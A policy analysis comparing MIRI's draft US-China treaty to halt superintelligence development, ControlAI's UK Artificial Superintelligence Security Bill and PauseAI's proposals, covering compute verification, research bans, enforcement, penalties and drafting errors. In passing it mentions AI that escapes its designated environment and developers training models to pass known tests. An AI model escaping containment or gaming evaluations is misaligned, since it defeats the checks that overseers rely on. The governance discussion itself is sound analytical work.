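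Checking what installed chips are doing is harder still. Companies could keep running their existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training new ones. They would use cameras and measure power and heat. Operators would also declare each job, and the Technical Body could rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the results matched. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables between the chips would make large-scale training impractical but still let a chatbot run. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

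The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container of uranium. It is much less useful on a computer, because people can use the computer to break the rules without touching it. Monitoring built into the chips would work better, but Scher and colleagues expect that developing a version that could resist a competent government will take another two to five years.

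Two other provisions are likely to cause trouble. One requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, for any training run above the reporting limit but below the ban. Either inspector could block a lawful project by a company in Brazil, for example, without giving a reason. The other provision lets the Technical Body give foreign inspectors less access to "more sensitive" facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without this concession, but a government that wanted to build a superintelligence in secret would probably do it in such a facility.

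### Restricting research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on computation ineffective, so the agreement restricts the research that produces them. The restrictions cover four kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and new ways to manufacture them. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. The Technical Body would divide restricted research into a controlled part, which could go ahead under supervision, and a banned part, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

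MIRI's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Most of that knowledge then belonged to a government project, whereas much of the knowledge needed to train an AI model is in published papers and in the heads of people at private companies. It is also unclear whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on that question. An American ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably be challenged in court on the same grounds.

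Officials would enforce the ban mainly by monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would track where such people worked, American and Chinese officials would interview them, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. As a gentler precedent, the agreement cites a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Those scientists badly needed jobs, whereas the treaty would take leading AI researchers out of some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

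MIRI's team concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed despite a research ban. It argues, however, that most researchers want to stay employed and within the law, that informers would expose some projects, and that inspectors might spot unfamiliar methods in the training code they review. This is a good case that a ban would slow research considerably, because researchers could no longer publish openly or run large experiments, but it does not show that either government could be sure the other had stopped. A secret advance would also leave the training limits too loose without anyone realising, since the Technical Body would test only the models that members had declared.

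### One suspected violation

Suppose in the agreement's second year American satellites find a Chinese smelter that still uses a lot of power but no longer seems to produce much aluminium. The United States sends its concern to China, the Council and the head of the Technical Body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and MIRI shortened the period because AI develops faster.

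If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. The Council, made up of the United States and China, has to approve it by consensus, so China can refuse, and nothing in the agreement allows the United States to overrule it. MIRI took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. MIRI's earlier draft provided for a majority vote in a fifteen-seat council, which MIRI gave up when it reduced the council to two.

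If China agrees instead, it must open the smelter within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries have to approve the members of the inspection team. No country has to accept more than twenty such visits a year.

Even if the Council decided at once, this could take six days. In that time, ten thousand hidden chips could exceed the training ceiling about five times over. The inspectors would still find the machines, because nobody could remove them unnoticed in a day, but someone might already have sent the finished model elsewhere over a cable.

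After finding a violation, the Council could order closer monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Each decision would again need China's vote.

If China blocked the process, the United States would have to rely on its own spies and on informers. The agreement protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and obliges members to offer asylum. A 1992 US law similarly set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. However, asylum helps only people who can get out, and a state hiding a secret of military importance would watch its staff closely. The research interviews might also reveal little, because the agreement lets an official from the researcher's own country supervise them.

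The article on "Protective Actions" allows any member to act without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. The member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. After that it may sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, state when it would stop, and take no territory. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding against itself.

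If one of the two main signatories refused an inspection, the other could therefore resort to unilateral force quite quickly. The procedure would work much better against a third country, where Washington and Beijing might well agree. Barring a state from voting on its own inspection would fix this problem, but each government would then lose the protection that makes the Council acceptable to it.

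### The licence for force

MIRI's legal argument rests on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The argument therefore depends on a right to strike first, which many international lawyers reject or limit to imminent attacks. A state outside the agreement would also not have consented to the new rule.

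Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but they are much weaker support for a treaty in which states agree beforehand not to retaliate when another member bombs them.

The argument for including such strikes in the treaty is that states would consider them anyway, and a clear threat deters better than a vague one. An explicit article can also attach conditions. The main objection is that the attacker judges its own evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a hidden data centre would be easier to imagine, and harder to disprove, than a stockpile of chemical shells. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could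 cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI calls force a last resort, but the text lets a government skip the earlier steps in an emergency and decide for itself what counts as an emergency.

### Changing the rules and leaving

The two Council members could amend the agreement for everyone, but only if both agreed. Other states could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. MIRI considers the need for both powers to agree a strength because neither could relax the limits alone under short-term pressure, but the same rule also makes the limits hard to tighten.

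The agreement has no end date. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from Cold War arms treaties, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Afterwards, the other members could still use force to stop it from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

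North Korea announced its departure from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. If the United States or China left MIRI's agreement, it is hard to see who could make that country hand over its data centres. MIRI mentions stronger devices, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft agreement.

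Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice because a country outside the agreement might suddenly start to catch up. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need to be free to respond before the outsider finished building one. This is probably closer to what governments would sign, but a member that wants to restart the race would also have a much shorter wait.

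### A halt with no fixed end

MIRI's commentary suggests the halt might end once researchers have been successfully solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. In practice, the restrictions would last until both Council members agreed to lift them or one of them left.

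Finke examined the exit clauses of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. But a ban on chemical weapons costs an economy very little, whereas AI might be worth a great deal, so governments would want to know what had to happen before a halt could end. Finke proposes a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for resuming development. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

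The important difference is that MIRI's text continues the halt if the parties disagree, so a government that wants to resume has to persuade the other side. Finke's halt expires after five years even without agreement, which lets that government reject every proposed condition and wait. Companies could also spend the five years preparing for the restart, which Finke acknowledges is a weakness of any fixed term.

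Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by using advanced AI to do the alignment research. If that worked, a ban on better models would delay the solution as well as the danger. MIRI answers that an AI capable of solving alignment might be too capable to trust, and that a weaker one might not help much. That seems a fair reason not to depend on AI for alignment research, but a weaker reason to stop safety researchers from experimenting on somewhat better models under close supervision. The exemption for safety evaluations may be too narrow to allow such experiments.

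### What each signatory would give up

By signing, the United States would give up its lead over China, which is around seven months on the estimate Finke uses. The case for doing so is that being first has no value if nobody can control what the winner builds. An American president who doubts that premise would see signing as giving China time to catch up.

China's concessions get less attention. The agreement restricts advances in chip manufacturing and requires American consent before China can buy chip-making machines. Depending on how strictly the Technical Body interpreted those rules, China's chip industry could remain behind for as long as the halt lasted. Each country would halt progress in a field where it hoped to gain, which might make the bargain balanced or give both a reason to refuse it.

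The treaty would put researchers and companies under far more surveillance. MIRI's team accepts that a government could abuse a register of chips and a list of scientists. It points out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports of sensitive technology, and it argues that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers who expect that outcome may accept the surveillance, but the comparison gives others little reason to. The protections are also weak. Inspectors must guard confidential information, and researchers may ask whether their work is allowed, but the draft gives them no right to appeal.

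A conditional treaty would avoid most of these drawbacks for now. Scher and colleagues doubt that a clear warning would come in time. They also object that if governments halt development only after someone has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control every computer that could run it, as well as those that could train another.

### What remains to be negotiated

The agreement leaves much to annexes that do not exist yet. They would have to define AI chips, list the machines used to make them, and explain how inspectors should monitor factories and training runs and how owners should destroy old chips. The Technical Body would have to list the approved training techniques and decide which research is controlled and which is banned. National parliaments would set the penalties. Unlike Miotti's shorter treaty, the fifteen articles have no provision on signature, ratification or entry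 into force, although several deadlines run from the day the agreement takes effect.

MIRI's staged path, which it offers as an illustration, would give governments time to fill these gaps:

1. The two heads of state promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
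3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would require little of either government, and a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons is a modest start. The fourth stage, putting the full agreement into effect, would require both governments to tell their most valuable companies to stop work on superintelligence. Better communication and tested equipment would make that safer to agree to, but would not give either government a reason to want it.

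Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and MIRI adds that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't". Scholefield and colleagues are less hopeful about persuasion alone. They suspect people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report AI incidents now to have evidence ready when politicians look for it.

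A treaty could also take longer to negotiate than its limits would stay current. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years, even though they already knew what they wanted to limit. If algorithms keep improving at recent rates, MIRI's training limits would be out of date in three or four years.

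## Writing a national ban: the British bill

A country can ban superintelligence at home without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty, and it already has the police, courts and prisons to enforce the ban. But its criminal law mostly applies only within its borders, and AI companies can move their work abroad. ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would therefore make building a superintelligence in Britain a serious crime and require the government to seek a treaty that would stop everyone else from building one.

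### From a regulator to a ban

The group began with a milder request. In 2025, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposed giving legal powers to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies and tests advanced models. AISI would have issued three kinds of licence:

- **A training licence** for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant would have to show how it would manage the risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
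- **A compute licence** for cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about a hundred H100s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- **An application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

A data centre just below the compute limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training limit, so any site that could reach it sooner would already have a licence.

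The brief also listed systems that would be banned at any size, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes from its designated environment, and AI that improves other AI. Read literally, the last ban would stop a company from using one model to write training data for another, which is common practice. A board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

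In December 2025 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill, called for a law that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. His LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposed that AISI monitor companies and enforce the law.

The full draft, dated May 2026, no longer includes the licences. ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who may pass enforcement to another public authority, and doesn't mention AISI.

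Unlike a licensing system, the bill gives companies no way to get permission they can rely on, and a company that follows every official precaution could still be prosecuted. The argument for replacing licensing with a ban is that licences would let companies approach superintelligence legally, one approved step at a time, and that the 2025 training threshold was ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training altogether.

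### The offences

The main offences and their maximum penalties are as follows.

| Conduct | What prosecutors must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or recklessness | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating one | Intention | The same |
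| Pursuing automated AI research | Intention | The same |
| Failing to take official precautions | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers would set later |
| Hiding or falsifying information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Obstructing an inspector or disobeying an official notice | Intention to obstruct, or no reasonable excuse for disobeying | Two years in prison and a fine |

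The word "facilitating" greatly extends the first offence, because it covers any activity designed to materially improve one of the four precursor skills (cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology). A person could therefore go to prison for life for deliberately making a model better at hacking, even if the model was far from superintelligence.

The bill also rules out the defences an AI company would try first. A person who intended to build the system can't defend themselves by showing that it would bring benefits, that the work followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research. A company therefore couldn't avoid the ban by calling its superintelligence project a medical one. The ban would also apply to a security firm that trained a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks so that the hospitals could fix them.

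Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, which also carries a life sentence, lets scientists work with toxic chemicals for protective purposes. ControlAI's draft has no such exception, and it binds the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would have to obey it too. This fits ControlAI's view that no government could control a superintelligence, but the defence ministry would surely ask for an exemption early in the bill's passage.

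### Recklessness and the presumption of risk

Few companies would admit to building something that could overpower the state, so prosecutors would probably rely on recklessness. They would have to show that there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence or helping to develop one. They would also have to show that the company either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would not have.

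Since a 2003 House of Lords decision on criminal damage, English criminal law has generally treated people as reckless only if they knew of a risk and unreasonably took it. The bill would also convict someone who never thought about the risk but should have. That standard is defensible for specialists working on a dangerous technology, but it is low for an offence with a life sentence.

The bill then makes the risk easier to prove. If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one, the court must presume that the risk was substantial. Prosecutors could therefore rely on a test showing that the model had become better at hacking. Without this presumption, both sides would call experts to argue about how far the model was from superintelligence, and the jury would probably have reasonable doubt.

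The presumption of risk, however, rests on the assumption that better hacking brings superintelligence closer, and the draft doesn't specify whether the defence may dispute this. The next rule, which lets the court infer recklessness from a failure to take official precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", wording that the presumption of risk lacks. Judges would probably let a defendant challenge it anyway, because human rights law protects the presumption of innocence, but an explicit sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

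In judging recklessness, the court must also consider any extra precautions the company took, but must disregard those designed to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. This might exclude training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use it and keeping it in a secure building. AI companies usually describe these safeguards when they explain why a powerful model is safe to release.

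### Punishment and destruction

The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater, the same as in the Online Safety Act of 2023. The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above £180 million. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, while a new laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could be fined at most £18 million. Its executives would have more reason to fear prison. The court must take seniority into account when sentencing.

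If an offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the larger company, that is about £2.7 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would add 5% of annual turnover, or half the original fine, which may be too little to deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it enormously rich. But prosecutors could bring new charges, because each day counts as a separate offence.

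After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, the court must order the offender to forfeit the model's weights, code, data, research records and hardware. The government must then destroy them unless it needs them as evidence or for an investigation. Destroying the weights is sensible, since anyone with a copy could run the model again, but destroying the chips is wasteful because a university could use them for something harmless. Many laboratories rent their chips, and the bill gives an innocent owner no way to get them back.

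Anyone in England and Wales can start a private prosecution unless a law restricts this. The Chemical Weapons Act requires the Attorney General's consent to prosecute its main offences, but ControlAI's bill has no consent requirement. A campaign group or a commercial rival could therefore try to prosecute an AI company under it, although the Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it.

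### Powers to act before anyone builds one

Most of the bill's powers apply well before a trial. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of computing power and publish a list of them. These suppliers would send the Home Secretary regular reports on their total capacity and largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

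These rules are weaker than the ones in the 2025 brief. A supplier must record what its customers are doing only "so far as is known", so it has no duty to ask them. A company that owns its chips and uses them all itself would report its total capacity but have no customers to record, so the largest AI projects could end up with the least detailed records.

Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant, copy documents and require staff to explain them. They could also test any AI system and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the detailed results. This would stop a developer from learning the questions and training its next model to pass. The bill lets a minister send inspectors without anyone else's agreement, whereas under MIRI's treaty China could refuse an inspection of its own site.

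The grounds for inspection include suspicion that someone is developing a superintelligence or automating AI research, but omit suspicion that someone is running a finished superintelligence. Inspectors could often enter on other grounds, because a company running one might also be a developer or a designated supplier. They could not enter a private home; the police would need an ordinary search warrant to do that.

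If inspectors found a problem, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering the company to stop an activity or turn off its equipment. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence.

An emergency direction goes further because it doesn't require the company to have done anything wrong. The Home Secretary could issue one if a model's precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security. It would last up to six months, and to renew it the minister would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. The power overlaps with the "kill switch" amendment for data centres, but it can apply to a single model or experiment.

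The safeguards are partly the wrong way round, because a suspension notice has no maximum length and the minister doesn't have to report it to Parliament. A cautious official might therefore prefer it to an emergency direction. Neither power has a right of appeal. A company could ask for judicial review, but the judge would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, and would not usually decide whether the model was dangerous.

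The bill would also require the government to prepare for the ban failing. Within six months of royal assent, the government would need plans for a precursor skill reaching a dangerous level, for a superintelligence project in Britain or abroad, and for a superintelligence that already existed. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police, essential infrastructure and what to tell the public. Officials would test them every six months. Parliament would see a summary, and its Intelligence and Security Committee would see the full version. A government could adopt this part of the bill even if it thought a ban was premature.

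### A London laboratory trains a better hacker

Suppose the bill is in force and ministers have made all the regulations it needs. A laboratory in London trains a new model to write software. Tests then show that the model can also break into networks that its predecessor could not.

The laboratory would have a good defence against a charge of intentional development if it was only trying to improve the model's programming ability. It would lose that defence if it trained the model on hacking exercises and rewarded it for succeeding. Those exercises would be an activity designed to improve a precursor skill, even if the laboratory wanted to help customers protect their networks.

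An allegation of recklessness would be harder for the laboratory to rebut. The improvement triggers the presumption of substantial risk, so the verdict would depend on what the laboratory had considered and whether it was reasonable to continue. If its previous model had also become better at hacking as it became better at programming, the result was easy to foresee. The laboratory's best evidence would be that it had filtered hacking material out of the training data, tested the model at intervals and stopped when the scores rose. If it saw the scores rising and carried on, the court would have to take that into account.

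Prosecutors would also examine whether developers had taken the official precautions. Developers would have to screen their training data, avoid rewarding precursor skills and manage related abilities, such as programming, that could indirectly improve those skills. Failing to do this without a reasonable excuse would itself be an offence. If the failure was materially connected to the risk, the court could also infer recklessness from it, which would support the more serious charge.

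A charge of automated research would depend on how the laboratory worked. If AI agents planned the experiments and trained the model while staff only read the results, managers could face life imprisonment even if the model had become no better at hacking. If an employee approved the plan before each important stage, the charge would probably fail. Deploying the model would be an offence only if the model could seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities.

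Individual employees have a narrow defence, which the company can't use. They must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to the offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A contractor who had labelled data without knowing what it was for might succeed, but the head of training, who had read the earlier test results, almost certainly would not.

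The laboratory could try to reduce its liability by reporting the result. The bill requires ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme so that people aren't afraid to disclose accidents for fear of prosecution. To qualify, the laboratory would have to show that it had taken the measures the scheme required. The scheme is important because tests that reveal a dangerous ability also produce evidence against the laboratory. Without protection for honest reporting, its lawyers might advise it to test less.

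### If the training runs abroad

Renting chips in Norway would do little to help the same team avoid the ban. Work counts as taking place in Britain if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there, and the team would still be designing and managing the run from London. An American executive who directed the London team could also be liable.

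If the company moved the team to California as well, it would commit no offence, because the bill excludes activities carried out entirely outside the United Kingdom. Cases between these two are open to argument. If a London head office approved a project's budget and chose its aims while engineers in California did everything else, a court would have to decide whether those decisions were a substantial part of the work.

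The company could then sell the Californian model to British customers. Deployment is illegal only for a superintelligence, so a model that was much better at hacking but not superintelligent could be sold lawfully in Britain, even though training it there might be a crime. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to its developer, but a foreign company with no staff or property in Britain might ignore it.

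The best argument against a purely national ban is that Britain would lose research jobs and some of its knowledge of what companies were building, while its citizens would face the same danger from models built elsewhere. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made a similar point about an earlier government plan. They argued that any British law on advanced AI must have an international scope, because the companies are based around the world and their models cross borders easily.

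ControlAI's bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections, enforcement and measures to bring in countries that stay out. The Home Secretary would have to hold or co-host an international meeting of ministers every six months and report to Parliament each year. The first report would have to set out what Britain wants from the negotiations and where it might pursue them.

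A court could order a minister to hold the meetings but could not make another country agree. The bill requires the minister to work with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It lets the minister decide whether to involve China, without which a worldwide ban would achieve little. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepts that the bill may not produce an agreement on its own but argues that it would force the government to confront the threat. He also points out that Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which would give ministers an obvious place to start.

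### What ministers would still have to write

The draft has 42 sections and is much closer to a usable law than MIRI's treaty with its missing annexes. A court could apply the ban on intentionally building a superintelligence without any further rules. The rest depends heavily on regulations, which ministers write after Parliament has passed the law:

- The bill names the four precursor skills, computing power and automated research, but none of them has legal effect until ministers describe it in regulations. They must do so, but they have no deadline.
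- Ministers must decide what precautions developers should take, again with no deadline.
- The fine for ignoring those precautions has no amount and no upper limit.
- Suppliers won't know how often to send their returns, or in what form, until ministers tell them.
- The schemes for self-reporting and whistle-blowing are due six months after royal assent.

The bill also doesn't specify the amount of the civil penalty for suppliers that break the monitoring rules, or who would impose it.

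An unwilling minister could therefore weaken the ban by being slow to make regulations. Until regulations describe the skills, the presumption of risk and the offence of automated research apply to nothing. A court might order the minister to act, but only after a long delay.

Even a willing minister might be unable to set the precautions, because the minister must first give Parliament evidence that they are adequate. Nobody has shown how to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

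The law takes effect three months after royal assent, but the protections for people who report accidents or wrongdoing may not start for another three months. If the King approved the bill on 1 January, an engineer could commit an offence carrying a life sentence from the beginning of April but might have no official scheme for reporting it until July. Bringing the offences and the schemes into force on the same day would solve this problem.

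### Faulty references

The May 2026 text contains several wrong cross-references besides the one in the definition of automated research. Most look like the result of adding or removing paragraphs without updating the references to match.

| Section | Reference in the text | Probable meaning | Effect of a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, on adding banned research aims | Subsection (5) | Subsection (4) | Ministers could add an aim without a vote in Parliament |
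| 18 and 25, on automated research | 14(1) | 14 | Little, because section 14 has only one offence |
| 20, on the fine for ignoring precautions | 13(7) | 13(9) | The offence has no penalty |
| 25, on inspecting suppliers | 12(9) | 12(10) | Some suppliers escape routine inspection |
| 34, on reviewing preparedness plans | 36 | 35 | The review period has no definition |

The mistake in section 6 could let a minister create a new crime with a life sentence without Parliament voting on it. ControlAI evidently wanted both Houses to approve any new banned research aim. Because the reference is wrong, the bill's default procedure would apply instead, and regulations would stand unless one House voted them down. Judges can correct an obvious slip in a law, but they are more reluctant to do so when the correction would help to convict someone.

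Other faults come from the wording. The definition of a "material" improvement applies only to the section on precautions, although the main offence and the presumption of risk both depend on the term. The whistle-blowing scheme grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", but that part covers offences such as obstruction, while the crimes a whistle-blower would most fear having committed are in two other parts. The schedule of six-monthly emergency exercises starts when the government publishes its plans, but the bill never requires it to publish them.

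A competent drafter could correct all of this in a day or two, and few campaigners' model bills reach this standard. The missing rules on appeals, innocent owners and defensive research would take longer because they require policy decisions.

ControlAI issued the draft again on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted that month has "capability" where the May text has "capabilities". ControlAI may have edited the sentence, or the law firm may have copied it slightly wrong, but the difference is not evidence that anyone corrected the references. Sobel could still submit a better text before the Commons debated the bill. The title had already changed by then. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives it as the Artificial Superintelligence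 Bill, without the word "Security".

### Does existing law already do the job?

Lawyers quoted in the press have said more about existing law than about the bill's clauses. Pinsent Masons reports that a British legal taskforce found businesses can already be liable for harm caused by AI, even if they did not intend it. For example, a doctor who relied on AI carelessly might have to compensate a patient, and a manufacturer might be liable for a defective product without being at fault. Such claims normally follow an injury, so they offer little protection against a system that might kill everyone.

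At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

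John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told a reporter that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material that it owns or has a licence to use. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright could therefore make a superintelligence expensive to train in Britain without making it illegal. Copyright also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, so it would allow a lethal model trained on licensed books.

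Breese describes a case that shows how little copyright law can do about training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging among other things that the company had copied its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Prosecutors under ControlAI's bill could face the same problem, though the bill's rule on work directed from London would give them more grounds for a case.

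Narayan's point about electricity and data centres applies to Britain in 2026, but new construction could make it out of date. Narayan also overlooks that a developer could download a foreign model and improve it on a much smaller cluster.

The government has not ruled out legislation. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers are considering narrower measures on national security risks. The emergency direction would be the easiest part of the bill for them to borrow. It relies on a test of risk to national security instead of a definition of superintelligence, creates no life sentence, and could apply to a model that a company had developed lawfully. It would need its own description of the dangerous skills, and companies would want a right of appeal.

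## Smaller requests: amendments, letters and PauseAI's proposals

Ministers who refuse to ban superintelligence may still accept a reporting duty or an emergency power, especially if campaigners attach it to a bill the ministers already want to pass. In 2026 the obvious choice in Britain was the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the rules on how power companies, hospitals and other essential services protect their computer systems, and extends those rules to data centres. PauseAI UK and ControlAI each helped draft amendments to it.

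PauseAI argues for keeping the public demand large. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. PauseAI chose a pause because it would give the most time, and would switch to a better option if one appeared. Supporters of a conditional treaty think this is too much to ask of politicians, and *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* adds that today's systems can do a lot of good. MPs who support a global pause also have nothing to vote for this session, though they can sign an amendment right away.

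PauseAI UK does both. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), its director, Joseph Miller, says the group backs smaller measures because they make AI safer directly and give the group credibility with politicians. He admits that campaigners face large short-term incentives to weaken their demands, and he thinks a name like PauseAI helps them resist. The group costs about £100,000 a year to run and has around twenty volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, so it has to choose its campaigns carefully.

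### PauseAI's treaty outline

PauseAI's treaty proposal outlines what a treaty should achieve but has no articles that a state could sign. Miller doesn't consider detailed drafting his group's strength, and generally defers to MIRI on treaty texts and enforcement rules.

The outline would set up an international agency to approve every model release and every training run above a size limit, which PauseAI suggests setting at one billion parameters, or weights. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about four hours. MIRI's reporting limit is about eighty times higher, so it would not require a report of such a run. University students can train models of this size, so the agency would need either an enormous staff or a higher limit.

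Developers could train a general model above a second limit only if its safety could be guaranteed. In the October 2024 version, a model was above this limit if it had more than a trillion parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. In February 2025 PauseAI replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-4 had scored about 86%.

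PauseAI's FLOP limit is ten times MIRI's ceiling, but its 86% exam threshold would cover many of the models in between, such as DeepSeek's V3, which scored about 88%. A fixed score also doesn't become laxer as algorithms improve. But much smaller models have since passed 86%, so the ban would now cover many that few people consider dangerous. Developers also can't be sure of a model's score before training it.

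In the February version, PauseAI also asks for a new way of making treaties, because the usual one is slow and prone to vetoes. It wants the new process to involve the United States and China, finish quickly, win the support of all countries, and let no single country block it. The last two aims conflict, because if a treaty needs every country's support, any country can block it by refusing to sign. PauseAI doesn't explain how to choose between them.

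The website AI for Less Suffering quotes another version, under which "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the release of a superhuman AI even if it was safe, or object to its instructions or values. Miller says this would give countries that fear being left out a way to demand their share of the benefits. He adds that the agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. That would make the agency more powerful than any government, so the size of the coalition that could stop it matters a great deal, but "sufficiently large" leaves that size undefined.

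### What the national branches ask for

PauseAI US, which operates independently of PauseAI's other branches, asks members of Congress for a pause and a treaty. De Simone, one of its organisers, thinks the group's main contribution might be persuading them that international coordination is feasible, which would weaken the argument that America must build advanced AI before China does. The group reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. But the president negotiates treaties, so a sympathetic member of Congress can do little more than call for one until the president agrees.

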